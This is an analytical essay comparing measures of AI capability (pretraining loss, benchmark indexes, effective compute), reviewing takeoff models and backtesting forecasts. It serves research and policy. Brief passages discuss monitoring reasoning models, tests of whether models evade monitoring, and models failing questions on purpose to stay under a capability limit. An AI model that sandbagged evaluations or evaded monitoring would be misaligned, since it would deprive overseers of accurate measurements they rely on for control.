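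The index is less dependable as a measure of pace. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic understated its earlier scores or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

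### Which of them is general capability?

The pragmatic argument supports both numbers. Each keeps changing after individual benchmarks saturate, and each can compare models released years apart. Loss may be better for such comparisons, because a company can run its old models on new text, whereas the ECI excludes models from before 2023 for lack of scores. But only the index can link benchmarks to one another, since it includes a formula for the expected score on each. Loss would need a separate formula to convert it into benchmark scores, and the formula for GPT-4o would be badly wrong for o3.

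A forecaster who accepts that forecasting needs a measure of general capability still has to choose between pretraining loss and a benchmark index. Both are respectable measures, but they rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

Defenders of general capability can reasonably reply that pretraining loss describes a model partway through its training, while people use the finished model. An engine's power differs from a car's speed, but that doesn't make speed meaningless. On this view, Kaplan's examples show only that loss is a poor measure of general capability and that the index is a better one.

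I think this reply is right about those examples, but it works by saying what the number is for.

The benchmark index is more useful for predicting what customers will be able to do with a model next month, while pretraining loss is more useful for estimating how much a company could gain from further RL. In both cases, a forecaster can choose the measure based on the question, without relying on the concept of "general capability".

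Loss and benchmark scores also ranked models differently before reasoning models existed. In Burnell and colleagues' study of GPT-3 and its contemporaries, models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. Measuring loss after all training, rather than after pretraining, would therefore not make the two rankings agree.

Forecasters can use both pretraining loss and a benchmark index. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher on the index. With its later training, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. If the two gains simply added up, GPT-4.5 with o3's later training would score about 159. They may not add up, but this is a specific prediction that forecasters could not have made from the index alone.

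Loss may also matter more for safety than Kaplan's examples suggest. Companies monitor reasoning models partly by reading their written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki reports that better pretraining is making OpenAI's models much smarter even without written reasoning, which weakens this kind of monitoring. Two models could have the same index score even though one reasons at length in writing and the other hardly needs to. Their pretraining losses would probably show the difference.

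### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's but warned against comparing their absolute levels, because each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) similarly argues that differences in tokenizer, vocabulary or test text can give equally capable models different losses.

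Kaplan allows comparisons of the curves' shapes, but even these need care. Suppose half the tokens in one company's test are so predictable that every model gets them right. They add nothing to the total loss, so they halve both the average loss and its yearly decline, and the company seems to be improving half as fast. They don't change the ratio of its later slope to its earlier one, so they would distort a figure like "0.156 a year" but not a claim like "seven times faster than before". The curves also have to include the same kinds of model. Anthropic's ends with its most capable internal system, whereas METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

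An outside auditor could solve much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and reporting the loss per character. The text would have to be absent from every model's training data, and the auditor would need access to the models before post-training, which companies rarely provide.

Pretraining loss has an advantage over the amount of training computation, which governments could also limit. Better training methods lower the loss without additional computation, so a limit on computation would not account for the improvement. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

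### When the measure becomes a limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow AI development as well as to describe it. Under the proposal, companies would adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

A limit on pretraining loss alone, set at 0.89, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also stop companies from improving pretraining, so they would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump as soon as the limit moved.

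If pretraining loss were not allowed to fall below a limit, it would probably become a less reliable measure of capability, as measures tend to once people make them targets (Goodhart's law). Loss has been a useful guide partly because companies had good reason to reduce it. Under a limit, they would have a reason to make it look high. A company could do this without making the finished model much weaker by leaving out training data that resembles the test, switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens, or ending what it calls pretraining early and doing the rest under another name.

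An index would have the same problem. Companies now want high benchmark scores, so the usual worry is that they train for the tests. If there were a limit on the index, they would want low scores, which are easier to get. A model can fail questions on purpose, and a company can develop abilities that the benchmarks don't cover.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead: a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Using three measures and auditing them would both make the results harder to distort. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests, mainly about how much weight to give loss.

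Forecasters would have to change their methods if companies adopted any such limit. Models would cluster just short of it, and the trend would flatten there. Forecasters who kept extending the old trend would predict too much progress on that measure, while those who treated the plateau as a general slowdown could miss rapid progress in whatever the limit didn't cover.

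## Using effective compute in models of automation and takeoff

People build causal models to forecast what happens when AI starts doing AI research, which a trend line can't show. These models are sets of equations in which money and chips produce more capable AI, and the AI takes over more work, including the research that produces better AI. Most of them link money and chips to automation through one number, effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it.

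Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits this number into three parts:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

If efficiency triples in a year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and companies spend twice as much, effective compute rises 8.4-fold.

### Estimating the efficiency factor

A curve can plot capability against training computation for models built with one set of methods. Better methods shift the curve to the left, because a model needs less computation to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the efficiency gain as the size of that shift.

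In principle, measuring the shift only requires knowing when an old model and a new one are equally capable. Stretching the capability scale wouldn't change which models tie, so effective compute could avoid the y-axis problem. But researchers rarely have two models that tie, so they use a formula to estimate where a tie would occur, and that formula depends on the scale's units.

Ho and colleagues use C = k ln F + b, where C is capability on their scale, F is training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate the efficiency gain in three steps:

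1. They find k from families of Llama models that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation. The average is 0.168.
2. They use that k to calculate b for other models. Among those that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They convert the rise into computation. Adding 0.297 to b raises capability as much as multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This is the source of the sixfold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. That estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

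Other modelers have used much lower figures. Davidson, aiming to be conservative, assumed that efficiency doubles every two and a half years, a 1.3-fold increase each year. Better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in about five years at the sixfold rate and in about 33 years at Davidson's.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson calls this period takeoff, and his model of it has three main parts.

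The first part sets how much effective compute a training run needs before AI can perform a given share of tasks. Davidson's best guess was that AI could perform 20% of tasks after a training run of 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10³⁶. Davidson chose this gap of four factors of ten as a compromise between weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five factors of ten. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

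The second part is a production function, which combines automated and human work into total output:

Y = (average of yᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ).

Here yᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When ρ is negative, it makes up for little, so the tasks that get the least work limit total output. Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks and people move to the rest. If AI does only as much of each automated task as people now do of each remaining one, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI does unlimited amounts of its tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the exponent is 3.

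| Share automated | Gain if AI only keeps pace | Gain with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The full model also includes tasks that only machinery can do, or, in software research, tasks that only computational experiments can do, so its gains are smaller.

The third part is feedback, which Davidson models by applying the same kind of function to research on chips and algorithms. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses it to find how many tasks AI can automate, calculates how much research gets done, and updates the efficiency of chips and software for the next step. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 with it. When Davidson varied all the inputs at random, the median was 3 years, and the middle 80% of results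 ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

The feedback also means that a wider gap brings full automation sooner if the threshold for full automation stays at 10³⁶, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute. A trend line would not show this effect.

### One essential task

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can automate 20% of the tasks in AI research, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the share reaches 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in successive years.

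Now suppose that one essential task, making up 1% of the work, needs a hundred times as much effective compute as the level that automates the other 99%. AI can do 99% of the work after four years, and the last task takes two more. But if automation speeds up research, and all growth in effective compute comes from research, the length of that delay depends on what limits the research.

| What limits research | Time to 99% | Extra time for the last task |
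|---|---|---|
| People can't usefully move to the remaining tasks | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Mostly computation for experiments | 3.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Only human labor, which moves freely | 2.0 years | About a week |

In the bottom row, people move to the tasks AI can't yet do, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − share automated). Using the share at the start of each step, the four factors of ten take 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 years. Once AI does 99% of the work, research runs 100 times as fast, and the last factor of a hundred takes a week. The middle row raises the same speed-up to the power of 0.2, because more labor helps only a little when experiments are the bottleneck. In the top row, research stays at its original pace throughout because it is limited by the last task to be automated.

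So the same essential task can delay full automation by a week or by two years. Davidson assumed that people move to new tasks immediately, which favors the shorter delay.

One capability number is enough to model all of this. The last task has a higher threshold, which a forecaster can represent by giving the curve a long tail. One number would not be enough if extra effective compute didn't help with the task, for instance because AI could learn it only from slow physical experiments.

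### Later models that keep the number

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts Davidson's idea into a model of the world economy. The share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the illustration, until it reaches 100%. An imaginary planner then chooses how much to invest in chips and research to maximize people's consumption over time. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the planner may spend more than 10% of world GDP on computing, about 50 times the level when the model came out, long before most of the benefits arrive.

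METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an S-curve instead of a straight line:

share automated = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)),

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half of AI research, and v is how readily extra capability turns into automation. METR assumes that physical computation is growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If v is 0.4, near the middle of METR's range, a year of such growth takes the share from 50% to 74%. Further years bring it to 89%, 96%, 98% and 99%, but it never reaches 100%. With slower growth in computation after 2029 and a range of values for everything else, the median date for 99% is in 2032.

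METR also assumes that no amount of work on one task makes up for too little on another, so automation speeds up labor by a factor of 1/(1 − share). On the S-curve, that factor minus 1 equals (E/E₅₀)^v, so it doubles at regular intervals if effective compute grows at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the same quantity, uplift minus 1, in its simple forecast for coding. With 13-fold growth in effective compute, METR's range for v gives doubling times of about 5 to 14 months, and Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months is at the fast end.

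### The AI Futures Project's models

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also uses effective compute, but it divides AI research into coding and research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It bases the threshold for the Automated Coder on METR's time horizons. After that milestone, takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much compute is available for experiments.

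With Eli Lifland's settings, this model's forecast for fully automated coding was about five years later than that of the model behind AI 2027. The older model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Fixing that and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research accounted for about two of the five years.

The threshold was the model's weak point. METR found that changing one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added uplift and revenue as other ways to set the threshold. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently." The methods use different data, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three feed into one model, with the same effective compute and the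 same assumptions about future chips and staff.

The forecasters now show the ECI on their website instead of effective compute, partly because they find it "increasingly fraught" to treat training computation as the single number that determines capability. This mostly changes the display, not the equations, because they calculate the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set to match the best model's 161 points in August and a growth rate of 15 points a year.

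### The forecasts of November 2026

An early test of the model came in November, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed to calculate that AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most bullish settings had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

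A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress would take about 14 times as much labor if only labor increased and research output grew with labor to the power of 0.2, as in the middle row of the illustration.

The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold estimate. In the median one, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in February 2027. The forecasters also tried simpler methods. A straight-line extension of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028.

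I put more weight on the simpler methods. Discarding futures that don't match the data is a sensible way to update a model whose equations are right. But if the model's error came from wrong equations, the few futures that remain may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

### Do tasks fall in one order?

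*GATE* ranks all tasks by complexity, and AI automates them in that order. Economic incentives can change when a task is automated but not the order. Davidson borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI as a rising tide that covers the lowlands of arithmetic before the peaks of art and science.

Real models have uneven abilities, so no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits them all. Davidson's framework partly allows for this, because "AI that can do 60% of tasks" may mean many narrow systems working together. The share of tasks that AI can do could then rise smoothly with effective compute even if each company's models learn tasks in a different order.

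That works for the economy as a whole but less well for the feedback, which depends on whether AI research is among the tasks automated early. Davidson therefore gave AI research somewhat lower thresholds, so that AI might automate 40% of research tasks by the time it could automate 20% of the economy's. The model then has two automation curves, but both still depend on effective compute.

The AI Futures Project's two skills, automated coding and research taste, also rise with the same effective compute. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. This came earlier than Halstead had expected, and he took it as a sign that automated coding was closer too. The inference makes sense if one underlying capability drives both skills. If companies had instead started to train for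 research taste, the result would be weak evidence about coding.

Suppose the last task in the illustration depends on a separate ability, and the effective compute relevant to that ability grows threefold a year instead of tenfold. The task needs six tenfold increases in total, which would take almost 13 years instead of six. More spending on AI in general wouldn't necessarily shorten that time.

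### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

When we multiply computation by an efficiency factor, we assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they have too little data to test it. They warn that methods may also change k, in which case the saving would depend on the size of the run.

Suppose a new method raises k from 0.168 to 0.20 and is no better than the old one at 10²¹ operations. To match the new method at 10²⁵ operations, the old one would need about 6 times as much computation, and at 10²⁷ it would need about 14 times as much. A researcher who tested the new method only at 10²¹ operations would find no benefit.

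A single efficiency figure for such a method is meaningful only at a specified scale. The gain also depends on both the algorithm and the larger computer, so it can't be cleanly divided between them.

Under the usual assumption that a better algorithm helps training runs of every size equally, capping runs at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁷ reduces effective compute 100-fold. With the new method, the reduction is about 240-fold, because the smaller run also benefits less from the algorithm. A cap would then slow AI more than these models imply. The assumption also matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without more chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such progress would at first accelerate, and estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors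 of ten. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, efficiency could improve less than that with a fixed supply of chips.

Some advances don't fit the formula. If a new architecture can do something the old one couldn't do at any size, its efficiency gain is infinite. Davidson excludes this case by assuming that 2020 algorithms could have produced AI able to do every cognitive task, given enough computation. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that effective compute doesn't separate such breakthroughs from methods that only reduce the computation needed, and says researchers understand too little about how the two are related to model them separately.

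### Training, later training and running

A company can spend computation on pretraining, on later training such as reinforcement learning, or on running the trained model for longer on each task. Models of automation and takeoff treat these uses as at least partly interchangeable. In *GATE*, using up to ι times as much computation per task has the same effect on capability as multiplying training computation by ι^(1/m), where m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations and run with 100 times as much computation per task is as capable as one trained with 10³¹ operations.

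*GATE* includes limits on how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Any one technique usually replaces only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and a model can't do tasks too far beyond its trained abilities, however much inference compute it uses.

Two systems with the same capability can also need very different amounts of compute to train and run. Suppose a company can reach the same capability by training with 10²⁷ operations and using 10¹⁷ for each answer, or by training with 10²⁸ and using 10¹⁵. The first option uses less compute in total up to about 90 billion answers, and the second uses less after that. You can't tell from a single capability number which system will do more work in the economy, so *GATE* tracks the compute needed to run systems separately.

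Effective compute has no separate term for training after pretraining, which has changed most since 2024. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training computation, and the company makes it ten times as large. Total computation rises by only 9%. If the model improves as much as it would have with ten times the total, a forecaster will record a 9.2-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half the total, making it ten times as large raises the total 5.5-fold, and the forecaster will record the same improvement as a 1.8-fold gain. Recorded efficiency growth would fall sharply only because the company could no longer expand reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total computation.

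In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought something like this explained the faster progress since 2024, and expected growth to slow again as reinforcement learning became most of the total. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite so far. A model with separate terms for pretraining and reinforcement learning could at least have let forecasters test the two explanations against each other.

### Which conclusions change

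METR defends simple models by pointing out that its own, with 8 parameters, reaches conclusions fairly similar to those of the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33. METR's model leaves out research taste and full automation, yet in most simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. METR suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

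This agreement is good evidence that the details METR removed don't matter much for that broad conclusion. It is weaker evidence for effective compute, because all of these models include it. Still, the broad conclusion would probably hold if effective compute were split into several numbers. If companies keep multiplying their computation and improving their methods, most abilities should improve a lot, even if at different rates.

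Some forecasts need more than effective compute. The date when automation goes from 99% to 100% depends on whichever ability is slowest to develop. Forecasts of what a cap on training compute would achieve change if efficiency gains depend on scale. The effect on employment depends on how many copies of a model companies can afford to run, and the speed of takeoff after coding is automated depends on research taste.

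A forecaster who wants only a date for the Automated Coder may not need effective compute, since the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolation of uplift gives results similar to its full model's. The full model is more useful for questions about changed conditions, such as a slowdown in data center construction. Its accuracy is hard to check against past data. METR wanted to test its own model on earlier data but thought this was probably infeasible, because AI automated so little AI research before 2025.

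## Testing whether one number predicts better than its rivals

Models of automation have hardly any history to test against, but benchmark scores go back years. In a backtest, a forecaster can pretend that it is September 2024, predict the next year's scores from what people knew then, and measure the errors. To test the weak version of the pragmatic argument, forecasters have to make these predictions both with and without a general capability number and compare the errors.

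### How to run a fair test

A fair backtest has four steps:

1. Choose a target outside the index, such as the best score on one benchmark by a certain date. Specify the version of the benchmark and the software that the model may use.
2. Choose a cutoff date and hide everything that came after it. If the forecast uses an index, recalculate the index from the scores available at the cutoff, because later models change the estimates for earlier ones.
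3. Give every method the same data, and settle its details before looking at the hidden results.
4. Compare the predictions with the results, then repeat the process with other cutoff dates.

The test should forecast something other than the index itself, because averages are easier to predict than their parts. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that training computation predicts overall performance on a large collection of tasks moderately well, but performance on individual tasks much less well. A good forecast of next year's ECI is therefore weak evidence that the ECI can predict anything else.

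The index has at least three rivals. One is the benchmark's own trend, an S-curve fitted to its best scores so far. Another is release date alone, which predicts that every model will get the typical score for its age. The third is a set of factors, with separate numbers for abilities such as reasoning and programming.

Researchers report the errors in two ways. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, in the same units as the scores. R² is the share of the variation in the hidden scores that the predictions account for. Guessing the average every time gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

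### Why filling gaps is easier than forecasting

Many published tests hide some of the scores of existing models and predict them from the rest. Each model's remaining scores show how capable it is, but a forecaster has to predict a future model's capability first, then convert that prediction into a score.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and the expected score is near 50%, where one more unit of capability raises the score by about 25 percentage points. Models typically score 6 points above or below what their capability implies. An existing model's capability is uncertain by 0.1 units, or 2.5 points, so the total error is √(6² + 2.5²), about 6.5 points. The capability of next year's best model is uncertain by 0.5 units, or 12.5 points, so the total error is about 13.9 points.

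Suppose a better index cuts the 6 points to 3. The error in filling gaps falls by 40%, from 6.5 to 3.9, but the error in forecasting falls by only 7%, from 13.9 to 12.9. A method can therefore be much better at filling gaps but improve forecasts only slightly.

Kearns's test on hidden puzzle types and ADeLe's predictions for new benchmarks both used existing results for the models tested. Ho and colleagues did much the same when they predicted METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%. Their index had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

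*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a test, designed without the ECI in mind, in which models forecast events in a simulated world. Among 31 models, the ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.63 with the ECI at the forecast horizon where the relationship was strongest. The correlation with ForecastBench, which uses questions about real events, was also 0.63, so the general index did as well as a test of nearly the same skill. Predictions based on a correlation of 0.63 still have errors about 78% as large as those from guessing the average.

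### Predicting strong models from weak ones

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set a harder test by withholding the strongest models. They ran a component analysis on 77 models and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

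To predict a new test, they used the formula

score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's three components, σ is the usual S-curve, and h is the highest possible score, usually 1. The weights β and the constant α differ for each test.

They fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The largest was trained with 75 times as much computation. Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, were known for sudden jumps, in which small models did little better than chance and large ones did well. The components predicted where the jumps would come much more accurately than training computation did.

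Computation was a weak predictor because companies differ so much in how efficiently they use it. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, which is some evidence against using only one. Their formula for predicting how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, gave a lot of weight to programming. It predicted GPT-4's results well from models that scored more than ten points lower.

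They also published their formulas in May 2024, so they could not adjust them to fit later results. That September, they checked the formulas on 20 newer models, including one trained with far more computation than any in the original data. The predictions were reasonably accurate, though somewhat off for mathematics problems that models had to answer without reasoning step by step.

But these predictions were still conditional, because someone had to run each new model on the eight benchmarks to find its components before the formulas could predict anything else. In May 2024 the formulas could predict what a model with certain components would score, but not when such a model would appear.

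### One average against several factors

*One Capability or Many?* makes the most direct comparison between one number and several. Zhu, who also built the hedonic price index, used a July 2026 leaderboard on which one organization had run all the tests. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request.

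Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor, but Zhu extracted three. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of this factor's variation (R² = 0.505), and removing the time trend lowered its share to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. Its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so it is unclear how much of the factor's strength comes from the date.

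Zhu then predicted the scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the scores on the other 11. Zhu fitted a formula to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth.

| Information used | R² on hidden scores | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Average of the other benchmark scores | 0.771 | 0.474 |
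| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors, timing and scale | 0.800 | 0.438 |

Predicting from one number reduced the typical error by 36% compared with predicting from timing and scale. Using three numbers instead of one reduced it by only another 9%. This further gain was unlikely to be due to chance, and it was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. It also appeared for seven of the eight other benchmarks.

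Among the single numbers, only a plain average predicted well. The first factor alone was barely better than guessing, even though it accounted for most of the shared variance. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction, so small changes in the calculation can shift it. A large first factor therefore doesn't guarantee a good index, and someone who wants one number may do better with the average.

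The advantage of three factors also depends on the prediction method. Three factors predicted better with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly split models into groups, the average did better on all four work benchmarks. The tree-based methods made larger errors overall, probably because 96 configurations are too few for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so such a small gain remains somewhat uncertain.

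Parallel analysis and tests of prediction led to different conclusions about how many numbers to use. With only 96 configurations, a second factor must be strong to pass parallel analysis, so a factor can fail and still improve predictions. For forecasting, how well the factors predict matters more than whether they pass.

This still tested filling in missing scores. Zhu didn't divide the configurations by date, and each one had scores on 11 other benchmarks, including the other three that imitate paid work. Predicting scores on a work benchmark from scores on three similar ones is easier than predicting scores on the first benchmark of a new kind.

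### From release date to a benchmark score

A real forecast has to start from something known in advance, such as the date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared direct forecasts with forecasts that went through a general capability number. That number was either the first component of a set of benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

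The route through a general number first uses a straight line to predict the best models' general number from the date, then uses an S-curve to convert that number into a benchmark score. The direct route uses the benchmark's own trend, an S-curve fitted to its record scores over time.

Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. They calculated the component only from earlier data and left out the benchmark they were predicting. The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for record-setting models on six benchmarks.

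| Intermediate number | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The most accurate method predicted the first component from the date, then the benchmark score from the first component. Its error was about a third smaller than the error from extrapolating the benchmark's own trend. This is the best evidence so far for the weak version of the pragmatic argument, because using the general measure predicted the scores of models from after the cutoff better than the method a forecaster would otherwise use.

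The general number didn't always help. Predicting from computation through Elo had the largest error of any route, 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 for predicting directly from computation. The comparison also used few record-setting models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

Part of the advantage may come from using more data. The direct route uses only models that set a record on the benchmark, whereas the S-curve in the second step uses every model. This helps forecasters, but any intermediate number known for many models could provide the same benefit.

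Pimpale and colleagues also ran the easier test, in which they knew the later models' first components. In that test, using the component instead of release date reduced the error by 53%, from 14.6 points to 6.8. The gain was smaller in real forecasting, as the example with 6.5 and 13.9 points would suggest, though the two tests cover different sets of models.

### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

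In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, because those ratings were available for nearly all leading models. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They made two separate forecasts of the best score in January 2026, 54% with a simple agent program and 87% with the best one available. At the time of the forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple program and 62% with the best public one, so the choice of program mattered a great deal.

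According to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, the record in January was 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 had set in November. The 87% forecast was six points too high, and a model reached that level in April. The 54% forecast was much too low. A leaderboard reproduced in gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists a top score of 76.8% for models using only a command line and a basic loop.

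The two errors went in opposite directions, so a wrong forecast of general capability can't explain both. If models' Elo ratings had just risen faster than expected, both forecasts would have been too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate programs, but the gap was about four points. Models had become good at working without elaborate help. Many models on the February leaderboard also reasoned at length, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts didn't allow for this.

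They also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97% on September 1, 2026, so the result fell inside the interval, but an interval of almost two years is easy to hit. They expected agents using a simple program to reach 90% only in January 2028, but the 97% also came from a simple program, at least 16 months before that date.

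According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI now considers the benchmark contaminated because models have seen solutions in training. If so, some of the rise in scores didn't come from greater ability. Pimpale and colleagues also didn't publish a forecast from the benchmark's own trend alongside the one from Elo, so their result can't show whether using the general measure helped.

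### Forecasting the index itself

Ho and colleagues forecast about 4.4 units by October 2028 by extending a straight line that rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that interval gives a gain of 1.35 to 2.01 units. On their conversion, each 0.1 units multiplies the time horizon by about 1.45, so the uncertainty in the slope alone produces an elevenfold range in time horizon. This is about the same as the range they give, from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

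They also checked what the same method would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose because it was about the worst possible time to make a forecast. Reasoning models arrived just afterwards, and every model that later set a record on their scale was a reasoning model. As a result, the forecast for the following year was too low, but only slightly, which is fairly encouraging.

The backtest used only one cutoff, though, and its target was the index itself. Ho and colleagues didn't compare the forecast with the trends of individual benchmarks, which reasoning models would also have disrupted, so the backtest doesn't show whether the index forecast had a smaller error.

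Forecasts made by extending the line have been too low more than once. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that in April 2026 Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend on Anthropic's own index. In November, Fable 5.2 scored at the top of Epoch AI's prediction interval. Extending a straight line can't predict a change of pace, so forecasters would like to detect one early.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When they doubled the pace of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but when they left the pace unchanged, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had used, so a forecaster who waited for the alarm would have kept using the slower trend.

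### Do trends beat judgment?

People also forecast AI progress without a formula. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected too little progress, as did the public. AI experts also expected too little, but were closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

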